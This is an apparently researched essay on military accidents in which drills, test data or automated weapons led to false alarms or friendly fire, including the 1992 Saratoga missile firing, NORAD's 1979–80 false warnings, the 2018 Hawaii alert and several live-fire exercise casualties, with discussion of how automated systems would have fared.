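The slides also mention a "hold fire" button, which the acquisition operator released shortly before the launch. The command centre could have used it to stop the missiles, but the person controlling the button believed they should be fired. The launcher's switches and plugs had the same weakness. The Los Angeles Times quoted a naval officer who described an eight-step launch process with "numerous checks and balances". Those steps might well prevent an accidental firing, but they did not stop a sailor who believed he had an order to fire.

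### The inquiry's causes and recommendations

The court of inquiry consisted of three American admirals, with a Turkish admiral as observer. The Naval Safety Command lists eight causes and ten recommendations from the court's report. The table sorts them by whether they mainly concern words, people or equipment, though several of the training items are about teaching people the right words.

| | Causes | Recommendations |
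|---|---|---|
| **Words** | The officers did not understand "arm and tune"; the command centre had no standard terms or checklists | Repeat orders back; put firing and non-firing checklists with standard terms in the operators' manual; set up a board to standardise phrases and system settings |
| **People** | The officer who started the drill did not make sure that everyone knew about it; nobody staffed the acquisition console during normal watches; nobody briefed its operator on arrival; he did not question the officers; no navy school took responsibility for teaching a uniform doctrine; the officers lacked training and qualifications | Staff the missile and gun consoles during normal watches; give fire control supervisors a higher security clearance; require officers to know the firing terms and how a drill differs from a real firing; review the training of aviation officers sent to ships;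 teach both procedures at the school for tactical action officers; use the accident in training |
| **Equipment** | None | Install controls that connect the stations and let the officers stop a shot |

None of the causes is an equipment fault, and the agreed facts also rule out any equipment or system failure. The separate circuits worked as designed, but they kept the radar operator's question from reaching the people who could answer it. The inquiry discussed the circuits mainly to explain why the crew in the mount was not to blame.

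According to the agreed facts, the launch might not have happened if someone had told the acquisition operator that it was a drill, or if the officers had known what the firing terms meant. Some of the other remedies look weaker on their own. Repeating orders back catches a misheard word, but the officers had heard "arm and tune" correctly and would have approved it again. The power to stop a shot would have been little use to officers who believed no shot was coming. Connecting the stations would have helped more, because the officers could have heard the crew ask whether the attack was real.

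The inquiry treated the officers' lack of training as a weakness but not as a specific cause of the accident. All four were on their first tour in a ship's permanent company. Only one had attended a formal school for the job, and it had not taught the vital steps in using the weapon. No navy rule at the time required anyone to repeat "this is a drill" during an exercise.

Yet the Saratoga was a well-run ship by the navy's own measures. Its operations department had won an award as the best on an east coast carrier, and an inspector had ranked its command centre first among the carriers he had visited. The Naval Safety Command lists above-average performance as one of six common traits of ships that have accidents. This may be mainly because high-performing ships get more demanding work, but it still suggests that inspectors were not testing for this kind of error.

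The navy's first response, two days after the firing, had been to announce that it would remove some of the parts that Sea Sparrow systems needed to fire, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NAVY RESTRICTS MISSILE SYSTEM* (1992). Commanders could keep the missiles working on selected ships that needed them for self-defence. The measure did not depend on anyone understanding an order, but it left the other ships less able to defend themselves. The Sea Sparrow had gone 17 years without a similar accident, so a permanent restriction would have been hard to justify to a captain who expected an attack.

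The navy has since upgraded the hardware and introduced standard terms and checklists. But people on its ships still relay information between separate circuits, and the Naval Safety Command warns that a single informal step in the communication process can make the other steps ineffective.

The slides list a letter of reprimand for the captain and non-judicial punishment, which an admiral imposes without a court-martial, for four officers and three enlisted sailors, including the acquisition operator. The two operators in the mount are not on the list. The inquiry had found that the firing operator was the "trigger" for other people's decisions "and little else".

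### The lawsuit

In September 1994, members of the Muavenet's crew and relatives of the dead sued the United States, with two claims for deaths and 299 for injuries. They argued that the navy had been negligent in waking a missile crew for an unannounced drill without telling them it was a drill. They lost in the district court in January 1996 and on appeal in February 1997. Both courts held that the case raised a political question, which American judges must leave to the president and Congress. The United States had meanwhile made voluntary payments to the Turkish government, and Turkey received an American frigate to replace the destroyer.

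The judges thought they could not call the silence negligent without deciding how closely a drill should imitate battle. Schlesinger wrote that the court couldn't tell how much information would make a drill safe without spoiling it as training. Crews do need to practise for surprise, but that concern fits the Saratoga poorly. The inquiry identified a failure to brief the crew, and nothing in its list of causes suggests that anyone withheld information to make the drill more realistic. The officers assumed the operators knew there was no real attack, so they could hardly have been testing how the operators would respond to one.

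Black also declined to say whether the missile crew should have demanded confirmation of the order, because ruling on that might weaken military discipline. She cited an earlier Supreme Court opinion that obedience to orders must be almost a reflex. The Naval Safety Command gives sailors nearly the opposite advice. It praises the two operators in the mount for asking and tells others to do the same when in doubt. A crew can follow both rules only if it has time to ask and can reach someone who knows the answer.

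### The F-14 that fired on an American jet in 1987

Five years earlier, a pilot from the Saratoga had fired a live missile in an exercise in the same series. On 22 September 1987, during Display Determination 87, an F-14 fighter from the carrier shot down a US Air Force RF-4C Phantom that was playing a raider. The War Zone's *The Bizarre Story Of How A Navy F-14 Shot Down …* describes the case.

The F-14's pilot, Lieutenant Timothy Dorsey, had expected to fly with a second fighter. Shortly before take-off he learned that he would fly alone, then that he should use an encrypted radio channel and that his mission had changed. He found the Phantom as it refuelled from an American tanker and followed it for about 15 minutes. When the Phantom began its mock attack on the carrier, Dorsey's crew asked the ship for their weapons status, and a controller answered "red and free".

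Dorsey was startled and asked the officer in the back seat whether the controllers wanted him to shoot, and the officer told him to. The officer had also made the radio call for a simulated missile launch, but Dorsey apparently missed the word "simulated". He fired, and the missile blew off the Phantom's tail. Both men aboard ejected and survived, though one later needed 32 operations on his back.

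Dorsey told a board of inquiry that he had believed the situation was real from the moment the plan changed. He said that pilots in his squadron had been talking about hijacked military aircraft, and that he had suspected the Phantom was one. The board doubted this, because he had watched it take fuel from an American tanker. The evidence for his state of mind is mostly his own testimony, and he had good reason to present the shot as an honest mistake. Admiral Jeremy Boorda, who commanded the battle group, called it "a deliberate act" and said that Dorsey had reacted "in a purely mechanical manner". (Boorda was also in overall command of the 1992 exercise.)

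Dorsey said that he had once failed a training simulation because he did not act decisively enough after hearing "red and free", which makes his account more plausible. The training had taught him to shoot quickly when he heard those words, but in the airborne exercise he was supposed to hold fire. If the training did not also teach him to ask whether the words belonged to an exercise, his instructors had rewarded the response that later nearly killed two people.

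Dorsey could see the American jet and had watched the tanker refuel it, while the Saratoga's missile crew had only three radar contacts and a voice on a loudspeaker. A better view of the target may therefore not be enough if the person who fires has learned to treat a code word as decisive.

### An automated launcher in the same position

Boorda complained that Dorsey had reacted mechanically, which is how a launcher that receives targets and firing orders over a data link is designed to react. Such a launcher would be in much the same position as the firing operator in 1992. The inquiry found that he had no independent means of telling whether a target was a friend or an enemy. He had to rely on the description passed to him. An automated launcher's radar would have found a ship at the position given in the order, because the Muavenet was there.

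The comparison has limits, because the Sea Sparrow crew did much of the work by hand. Nearly eleven minutes passed between the order to arm and the launch. An automated launcher might need only seconds, which would leave less time to notice a mistake. But it would not react to the urgency in an officer's voice, and it could display "live missiles armed" on the officers' screens, the fact they most needed and lacked.

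Software could also remove the ambiguity of "arm and tune" by requiring whoever enters an order to mark it as live or simulated. If the officers had entered the order themselves, this would have made their intentions explicit. But if the acquisition operator had entered it, he would have chosen "live" in good faith, and the launcher would have received a clear instruction to fire.

The radar operator asked for confirmation, but the person who answered him was sincerely mistaken. A designer could program the launcher to ask the same question, but this would have prevented the launch only if the question had reached the tactical action officer, who knew that it was a drill.

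## Test data that warning systems took for real

The Saratoga's missile crew wrongly believed a fight had started, but the ships on their radar were real. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack in which every missile came from test data.

### How a simulated attack reached the screens

NORAD used a group of computers called the 427M system to process reports from satellites and radars around the world and send warnings to American and Canadian command posts. The system was years late, and engineers were still testing it on the same computers used to watch for real missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, NORAD's staff had seen the danger and asked for an isolated test computer, but got no money for one.

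The test planned for that November simulated World War III. The U.S. Space Force says it was supposed to run on an off-line backup system to try out new warning software. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, data from the simulated attack instead flowed into the operational side of the complex for three minutes.

The screens showed 1,400 approaching missiles, according to a National Security Archive posting. The same warning appeared at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's command centre. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, Wright (2015) describes the pattern as unmistakably that of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. Because the screens agreed, a local glitch seemed unlikely, but they were all showing the output of one system.

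Ten fighters took off, and so did the airborne command post from which the president would have directed a nuclear war, without the president aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, but according to the Pentagon's internal account at the time, no nuclear forces had raised their alert.

The sensor data showed that there was no attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, explains that satellites detect the heat of a burning missile motor and radars then track the missile. These are different physical signs, so one cause is unlikely to fake both. The test data had entered the system after the sensors, which continued to report nothing unusual. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that leaders ruled out retaliation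 after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm the attack. NORAD formally concluded after eight minutes that no attack was under way, although its officers later said they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start.

They had good reason to doubt it, because the command posts held 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate possible threats to North America, and none turned out to be an attack. Only two, including the one for the November alarm, led to the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nobody had ever convened the third and last level, which brings in the president.

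Eight minutes was still uncomfortably long. The president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to a memoir by Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, quoted by the National Security Archive. Gates also writes that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at three in the morning about 2,200 Soviet missiles and was a minute away from phoning the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Writers usually date this call to November 1979, but the Pentagon said that alarm began at 10:50 a.m. Washington time. The time of the call fits a different false alarm, which began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, and Gates may have merged the two.

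### The story of the wrong tape

According to the National Security Archive, the simulation was already running as a test of the 427M computers when it somehow crossed to the regular warning display. The Archive calls the popular story, in which a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer, a distortion. The Union of Concerned Scientists repeats that story, and *Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives a version with a disk instead of a tape.

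NORAD's investigators could not explain how test data had entered the live warning system. They worked for four months, like an aircraft accident board, and ran their last test on 14 February 1980. A month later, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that they could not reproduce the exact failure of a device called the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

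Other officials sounded more certain. The State Department told NATO allies that part of a test tape had gone out by mistake and that no operator was to blame. In 1985 the head of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, blamed "lax test procedures". Both explanations may be right, and running a simulated attack so close to the live system was certainly lax. But neither explanation shows at which step the test data entered the live system, and the declassified letter doesn't either.

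Since nobody knew what had failed, it was safer to move the tests to other computers, where the same failure could not reach the warning screens. Better labels and training might have been enough to prevent a repeat if a technician had picked up the wrong tape.

### Two more leaks in March 1980

Before NORAD could do that, test data got through twice more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases in memoranda written within two days.

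On 5 March, engineers were checking a new west coast radar for detecting missiles launched from submarines. Two simulations went well, but during a third, the radar's computer identified one simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. Staff there recognised the error immediately but still convened a missile display conference, the first of three conference levels, within about a minute. The radar was not yet operational, and the contractor was to correct the software.

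The next day NORAD ran a test with a satellite ground station in Australia, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command. The organisers had told everyone involved 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights in the command centre and kept a voice line open. During the test, someone in Australia set a switch to the wrong position, and the station transmitted test data as real. One memorandum blames the operator there, while another says that staff in the United States had ordered the wrong position. Because of the preparations, everyone knew at once what had happened.

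No forces reacted on either day. Still, William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, seems to have doubted that the military had done all it could to keep test data from being mistaken for real data. He sent an assistant to NORAD to recommend further safeguards.

The March leaks were smaller than the one in November but more worrying in one respect, because the false data came from a radar's own computer and from a satellite station, where operators would look for confirmation. In November, operators could still check the false display against the sensors. A radar could still have contradicted the false satellite data in March, or vice versa, but only if the exercise had not simulated both. On 6 March, people's knowledge of the test protected NORAD.

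On 15 March, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands to train its troops. One seemed for a time to be on a path that could end in the United States, and NORAD called a threat assessment conference. The sensors had detected real missiles, and because the exercise was Soviet, no marker or briefing on the American side could have identified it.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

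The alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 often appear in the same lists, but a faulty 46-cent chip caused them, not a simulated attack. NORAD kept its lines to the other command posts open by constantly sending filler messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos.

On 3 June the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing and the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed between posts. Three days later the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the crews started their engines again.

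Only the first of those three clues would have helped much in November. Engineers had designed that simulation to look like a plausible attack, so its numbers made sense, and the command posts received the same picture. Officers could check it only against the sensors and what they knew about the test schedule.

Investigators were more confident that the chip was at fault than they were about the cause of the November failure, but they were not entirely sure. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to President Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

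### The repairs and the auditors

NORAD then got the separate computers it had asked for. The off-site test facility in Colorado Springs cost $16 million, reproduced the functions of the 427M system and had no electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain. Hart and Goldwater report that the approvals, which normally took 12 to 18 months, took less than two months, and that the facility began work on 29 September 1980.

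After the June alarms, NORAD replaced the filler in its messages with an ordinary communications test in another format, so that a corrupted line check would no longer resemble an attack. New software compared each outgoing warning with the data it was based on, and a new display let NORAD's staff see for the first time what they were sending to the other posts. The Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. It now required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first.

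The error checks would not have prevented the November alarm. They can confirm that a message left the building as the computer composed it, but a simulated attack can pass through every stage without a wrong digit. Physical separation was the remedy for that, but it cannot always be complete. A test like that of 6 March, which rehearses the links between a ground station and several command posts, has to use at least some of the real network.

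In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO judged the repairs favourably and expected no repeat of the November alarm, because NORAD no longer tested software on the live system. It blamed the failures on faulty procedures and too few software checks, and rejected a theory that the rules for buying government computers had caused them.

Four years later GAO's head, Charles Bowsher (1985), told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that NORAD had dealt with the original faults but that "false events have not stopped". The unclassified testimony gives no causes for the newer events, so it is not evidence that test data had leaked again. Bowsher also reported that NORAD's computers and those at the other three command centres processed data differently and could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had known this since 1980 and had resolved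 about half of the differences. Disagreement between the centres had helped to expose the false alarm in June 1980, but it is a less reliable sign of a false alarm if the computers sometimes disagree about genuine data.

### The Hawaii alert of 2018

In Hawaii, a person mistook a drill for an attack, and automatic equipment then sent the false alert to the whole state. The state's emergency management agency was rehearsing for a North Korean missile. The drill began with a mock phone call from US Pacific Command, the regional military headquarters, and should have ended with a test message that went no further than a federal computer gateway. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the preliminary findings of an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks.

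The agency often ran the drill without notice. On 13 January 2018, the midnight shift supervisor chose to run it during the 8 a.m. shift change because that was a difficult time to respond. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing staff and so was not in the room to oversee the incoming staff.

At 8:05 the midnight supervisor played a recording over the phone to three officers. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle departed from the script and used the text of a real public alert, including the words "this is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he heard those words but not "exercise". The others heard "exercise" and knew it was a drill.

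At 8:07 the officer picked a live alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The software displayed the same prompt it used for tests, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer clicked "yes", and a warning of an incoming ballistic missile went out to phones and televisions across Hawaii.

Wiley could not rule out that the officer had known it was a drill and chosen the wrong menu item, because the officer had refused to talk to the investigators. The officer had correctly remembered the words "this is not a drill", which counted in his favour. The final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, accepted that he "believed that the missile threat was real". A clearer menu would help prevent accidental selections, but it would not stop an officer who means to send the live alert.

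Phone companies and most broadcasters relayed the alert within seconds of the click. The FCC's Nicole McGinnis (2018) testified in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that they have no discretion under the system to question an alert. Some broadcasters didn't relay it because they had not set their equipment to forward such messages automatically, which officials treated as a fault to correct. Automatic forwarding makes sense in a real attack, since the agency's director estimated only 15 minutes between launch and impact, but it means that nobody checks an alert after it is sent.

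The officer's own phone sounded at 8:08, and by 8:10 the agency's director had told Pacific Command, which already knew, that there was no missile. Yet the correction did not reach phones and televisions until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. The agency had never planned for a false alarm. Its cancellation at 8:12 stopped equipment from repeating the alert but did not recall it or tell anyone that it was false. Calls from the public jammed the phone lines. The agency posted a denial on social media at 8:20. The governor repeated it four minutes later, delayed because he did not know his Twitter password. Staff then asked the federal emergency agency which type of correction to send. They did not need to ask, according to an exchange in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025), the published record of an April 2018 hearing.

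The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it. According to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), the state suspended missile drills, required a supervisor at any future drill and two people for every test or alert, and prepared a correction message in advance. It also asked its software supplier to separate test alerts from live ones. The FCC also recommended that agencies limit who can write or change a drill message, and think carefully before running drills without notice.

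McGinnis said that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because only one officer believed the missile was real. That is probably true of this case, but the second officer would have heard the same recording and might have made the same mistake. Controlling the wording of drills deals with the error closer to its source. There is still pressure to make tests realistic, however. In July 2018 the FCC set out procedures for local officials to run public tests with the same codes and processes as a real emergency (FCC 2018).

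### Why nobody fired

Hawaii's alert system was not connected to any weapon. The state cannot detect missile launches and depends on the military to report them. Pacific Command had its own information and detected no threat. It did not receive the alert directly, because its operations centre could not take text messages. The officer's mistake frightened many people, but it could not change the evidence on which the armed forces would have acted.

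NORAD's false alarms came closer to causing the use of force. Hart and Goldwater were reassured that trained people evaluated the data at every step and that only those people could order a response. They also recommended that the commander who decides whether an attack is under way not be the one who responds to it. Brown similarly told Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible act.

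The false warnings set off smaller military steps by mistake, but no irreversible acts. A single false indication was enough for crews to launch fighters in November and start bomber engines in June. On 3 June the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the procedure was already under way. Retaliation required more senior people and further evidence, and was never close.

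If a computer had controlled retaliation and relied only on NORAD's display, it would have received three minutes of data showing 1,400 missiles, and nothing would have made it wait for the other five minutes. A better program could have kept part of the protection by requiring satellites and radars to agree. It would not have fired in either November or June, and it might have recognised the false alarm faster than NORAD did.

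A program would have had more trouble with an exercise that simulated satellite and radar data together. The staff on 6 March could dismiss false data from a satellite station because they had known about the test for three days. Someone would have had to enter that information into a program too, through a channel that the misplaced switch did not affect. The program also would not have telephoned anyone to check data that a person might find odd.

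The National Security Archive cites Sagan's argument that a false alert might have had worse consequences if it had overlapped with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The launches of 15 March show that this could have happened. Four missiles don't look like 1,400, but the sensors would have detected something instead of nothing, and both people and software would have found the false attack harder to dismiss.

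In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation. It could start a strike under conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the country's leaders. Perimeter still left the launch to a few officers in a deep bunker, but with their leaders out of contact, they would have had hardly anyone to ask whether the attack was real.

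## Automated weapons that hit participants in live-fire exercises

The danger in a live-fire exercise is that the weapon will hit something other than its practice target. Nobody has to work out whether an attack is real, as people did at NORAD and in Hawaii.

Live-fire exercises killed and injured participants long before weapons were automated. The Naval History and Heritage Command, the US Navy's history office, lists two deaths in 1918, when battleships' practice shells hit other American ships, and four injuries in 1978 from a destroyer's dummy shell. An automated weapon can also pick the wrong target itself, but when one hits friendly forces, official investigators often find a cause other than the machine.

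### The Yūgiri and the towed target, 1996

On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri was taking part in RIMPAC, a multinational naval exercise, about 1,600 miles west of Hawaii. An American A-6E Intruder attack jet was to fly past, towing a target about six feet long on a cable, which the ship's crew would shoot at with a Phalanx gun. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* describes this as a test of how quickly the crew could respond. They had to identify the jet, then find the target behind it and open fire.

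The jet approached from the left at 700 feet and 340 knots. The Phalanx, firing about 50 rounds a second, hit the jet instead of the target. The jet's engines caught fire and its hydraulics failed. Both men aboard ejected, and a boat from the Yūgiri rescued them within minutes.

A Japanese defence official at first suggested a mechanical fault. According to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996), defence officials in Tokyo disliked the idea that their forces could not tell a plane from a target far behind it. They said the American-made gun's programming should have kept it from shooting down the plane. Japan had some reason to prefer this explanation, since one of its F-15 fighters had accidentally shot down another the previous November.

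In October 1996, the Japanese Defense Agency blamed two officers instead. It found that the gunnery officer had ordered the crew to fire before anyone contacted the American plane to confirm its position, and it faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake (*Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese*, The Virginian-Pilot, 1996).

Published figures for the length of the tow cable differ widely. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while the Japanese official in charge of training said 100 metres. *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* (2009), a user-written entry in the Aviation Safety Network's accident database, gives 5.5 to 6 kilometres, or about 3.5 miles.

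The cable's length determined how long the crew had to tell the jet from the target. At 340 knots, a target on a 2.5-mile cable would pass any given point 23 seconds after the jet, so the crew only had to wait for the jet to go by. On a 100-metre cable, the target would follow about half a second behind. The Phalanx can fire two seconds after detecting a target, so even a well-timed order would then have put the jet in great danger. The agency's finding that the order came too early makes more sense if the cable was long.

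An early order explains why the gun was free to fire, but not what happened to the programming meant to protect the plane. The crew may not have switched that protection on, it may have failed, or the officials may have been wrong about it. Without it, there was little to stop the gun from firing at the jet. A person who knows that a towing aircraft is coming can wait for the second echo, but a gun with no category for towing aircraft may shoot at the first echo that meets its criteria. The inquiry identified a mistake by the crew, which the gun did not correct.

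Navies have since added infrared and video cameras to the Phalanx. TWZ says these cameras help crews recognise friendly aircraft. They could have helped aboard the Yūgiri, because a jet looks very different from a six-foot target.

### The El Paso and the Iwo Jima, 1989

Seven years earlier, on 11 October 1989, the cargo ship USS El Paso was exercising with the assault ship USS Iwo Jima in the Atlantic, about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. NAVSEA's *Naval Vessel Historical Evaluation* (2019), a short official history of the El Paso, records that Phalanx rounds struck the Iwo Jima's bridge, killing an officer and injuring a sailor.

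According to popular accounts, the gun hit a target drone and then fired on it again as it fell towards the sea. If so, the gun wrongly treated falling wreckage as an incoming threat. But NAVSEA's entry mentions neither a drone nor a cause. The navy's first statements did not establish whether whole projectiles or fragments had hit the two men.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's long list of accidental casualties omits the accident. So does its shorter *U.S. Navy Surface Ship Accidents Since World War II Resulting in Fatalities*, which does include a burst steam valve that killed ten people on the Iwo Jima a year later. These omissions cast little doubt on the event, since the shorter list openly excludes whole classes of accident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Stands Down to Study Its Accidents*, the navy sharply cut flights and ship movements for 48 hours that autumn,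 after seven warship accidents since 11 October, the day of the El Paso accident.

It is therefore well established that the El Paso's gun killed the officer, but not why. The gun may have followed falling wreckage, or the firing direction may have been misjudged. Either would have had the same result, and the public record doesn't show which happened.

### The South African "robot cannon", 2007

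On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers at Lohatla, a South African army training centre. The official account describes a much less automated gun than the "robot cannon" in online stories, which said that a software fault made it run out of control.

The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, described the accident to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). Eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart and facing the same way, with ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. Another battery had done the same exercise two days before, and each gun had fired at least 500 rounds without trouble. That Friday was the first day with live ammunition for the soldiers on the line.

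The guns had two modes. In electric mode, the barrels could move, but a computer kept them within boundaries the crew had set beforehand. In manual mode, which all eight crews were using, the crew aimed the gun at a target and then clamped the barrels in place.

The gun at the right-hand end of the line jammed. Technicians repaired it while the other guns went on firing, which Lekota called a normal drill. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left, towards the other seven, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells. The shells hit the next gun and soldiers all along the line, killing nine and injuring 15.

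Accounts differ on how long the burst lasted. Lekota said in a written statement that it lasted less than a second, while *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) reports him as saying an eighth of a second. The shorter time is hard to believe, because a single barrel would have had to fire more than twice as fast as the Yūgiri's Phalanx. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. By any of these accounts, the soldiers had almost no time to get out of the way.

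A board of inquiry under a retired general reported in January 2008. The board found that the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun sideways had broken, Semono (2008) wrote in *Lekota*. The lever's full name, "hand-motor actuator selector", suggests that it switched the gun between turning by hand and by motor. The board's engineers learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country. Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about that failure or how to correct it.

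The strongest support for this explanation is that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, so the part was evidently prone to breaking. But the same figure suggests that a sheared pin did not always make a gun swing round, so something else may have contributed at Lohatla. The army took the guns out of service, and the board recommended a redesign and new acceptance tests.

The board and the police both ruled out a software fault. Their conclusion fits what Lekota had told parliament, because a gun in manual mode does not choose its own targets or aim itself. The computer's role at Lohatla may have been too small. Its boundaries applied in electric mode, but in manual mode the crews relied on a clamp, which did not hold the gun. It is unclear whether the boundaries would have stopped a gun with a broken gearbox connection.

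The board and the police also ruled out human negligence, but Richard Young, who ran a South African defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that there must have been some. He said the available information suggested that nobody had fitted the gun's end-stops, which keep a gun from turning beyond a chosen arc. He said the end-stops would also have shut off the gun's electrical and hydraulic systems.

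Young and the board could both be right. A broken part could have started the gun turning, and without end-stops it could have kept turning until it pointed at other soldiers. But Young was an outsider who gave no source for the claim, and neither Engelbrecht nor Semono reports a reply from the board. The mechanical failure is fairly well established, while the claim about the end-stops is plausible but unconfirmed.

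### Missiles that hit something else

A guided missile can hit people much farther away than a gun can, and it can change course after launch. In 1988 an American navy jet fired a practice missile without explosives at an old hulk northwest of the Hawaiian island of Kauai. The Los Angeles Times' *Missile Kills Merchant Ship's Crewman* reports that, according to the navy, the missile's guidance system locked onto an Indian merchant ship, the Jagvivek. The impact killed one of the ship's crew.

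The navy had closed several thousand square miles of ocean and announced the closure in a notice to mariners, so the Jagvivek should not have been there. The missile's guidance evidently could not distinguish a ship that had strayed into the area from the target hulk, so safety depended on the notice keeping other ships away.

#### Siberia Airlines Flight 1812

On 4 October 2001, a Russian airliner was crossing the Black Sea from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk while Ukrainian forces in Crimea fired at target drones. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M RA-85693, Thursday 4 October 2001*, a long-range S-200 anti-aircraft missile missed its drone and homed in on the airliner. It exploded about 15 metres above the plane, killing all 78 people aboard. The head of a Russian state commission, quoted by BreakingNews.ie, said the missile had flown 154 miles in 220 seconds.

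The Interstate Aviation Committee, a Moscow-led body that investigates air accidents in former Soviet republics, made the official finding. FlightGlobal reported that the wreckage had shrapnel damage, and that investigators had found what seemed to be parts of an S-200 and traces of its explosive on victims' clothing.

Ukraine at first denied that its missile was involved. The head of its Security Council later said that an unintentional hit could be the cause, ABC News' *Russian and Ukrainian Officials* reports. According to the Kyiv Post, the government paid $15.6 million to victims' relatives between 2003 and 2005.

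Ukrainian courts nevertheless found the case unproved. An appeals court upheld a decision that the committee's findings did not support its conclusion, but it did not consider what had caused the crash. The Moscow Times' headline, *Ukrainian Court Decides Missile Not Behind Crash*, overstates the ruling.

The Ukrainian government's lawyer, Andriy Kozlov, argued that the launch times in the committee's documents differed by up to a minute. He also said that the metal balls in victims' bodies varied, while those in an S-200 warhead are usually identical, and suggested that the balls in the bodies could have come from another explosive device. He said that nobody had found parts of the missile at the crash site, which conflicts with what investigators had told the Russian press. Kozlov admitted that he did not know what had brought the plane down.

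An S-200 launch minutes before the crash, the shrapnel and the explosive traces make a missile strike by far the most likely cause. Both governments had an interest in which cause was accepted, however, and the committee may well have been careless about times.

The reason the missile homed in on the airliner is less clear. An S-200 missile steers towards radar signals that a ground station bounces off the target. Kozlov pointed out that, according to one part of the investigators' materials, control over the missile had been lost, while according to another, radar had followed the plane until the warhead went off. If the ground station was pointing its guidance beam at the airliner, the missile was working as designed, and the people or equipment on the ground were at fault. If the beam was still on the drone, the missile itself probably went astray.

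#### The Konarak

On 10 May 2020 an Iranian missile hit the Konarak, a navy support ship, during an exercise near the port of Jask in the Gulf of Oman. *Iran Sinks Warship, Kills 19 in Friendly Fire Incident* (Dahlgren, 2020) reports that the Konarak released a training target and stayed too close to it, and that the frigate Jamaran then fired a Noor anti-ship missile at the target. At least 19 sailors died and 15 were injured.

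According to the defence publisher Janes, Iran's navy initially said that a support vessel had "crashed", killing one person. It later gave the full toll but did not explain the accident, and the claim that the ship had not moved to a safe distance came from unofficial reports. Iran's army did acknowledge the missile, according to CBS News' *Iran says 19 sailors killed, 15 wounded in missile "accident" at sea* (2020). State media said that the ship had sunk, according to DW's *Iran missile strikes own ship* (2020), but Janes describes pictures of a badly damaged ship that had been under tow.

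The strike almost certainly happened, since Iran had little reason to invent it, but its cause is uncertain. The Noor is guided by its own radar in the last part of its flight, and that radar could have locked onto the ship because the smaller target was close by. The Jamaran's crew could also have aimed at the wrong radar echo. Iran does not appear to have published an inquiry that would settle the question.

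### Which of these were the machine's mistake

The Jagvivek is the only fairly clear case of a machine misreading its situation, because the navy itself said that the missile's guidance had locked onto the wrong ship. The Konarak may be another case. Flight 1812 is one only if the missile left the guidance beam, and the El Paso only if the story of the falling drone is true. On the Yūgiri, an officer released the gun to fire too early, and it aimed at the wrong object. At Lohatla, soldiers had aimed the gun and a part broke, so the machine had nothing to misread.

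Although the causes differed, in every case people were within range of a live weapon. The safe distance depends on the weapon. The soldiers at Lohatla were 20 metres from the next gun, while the airliner was about 150 miles from the launcher.

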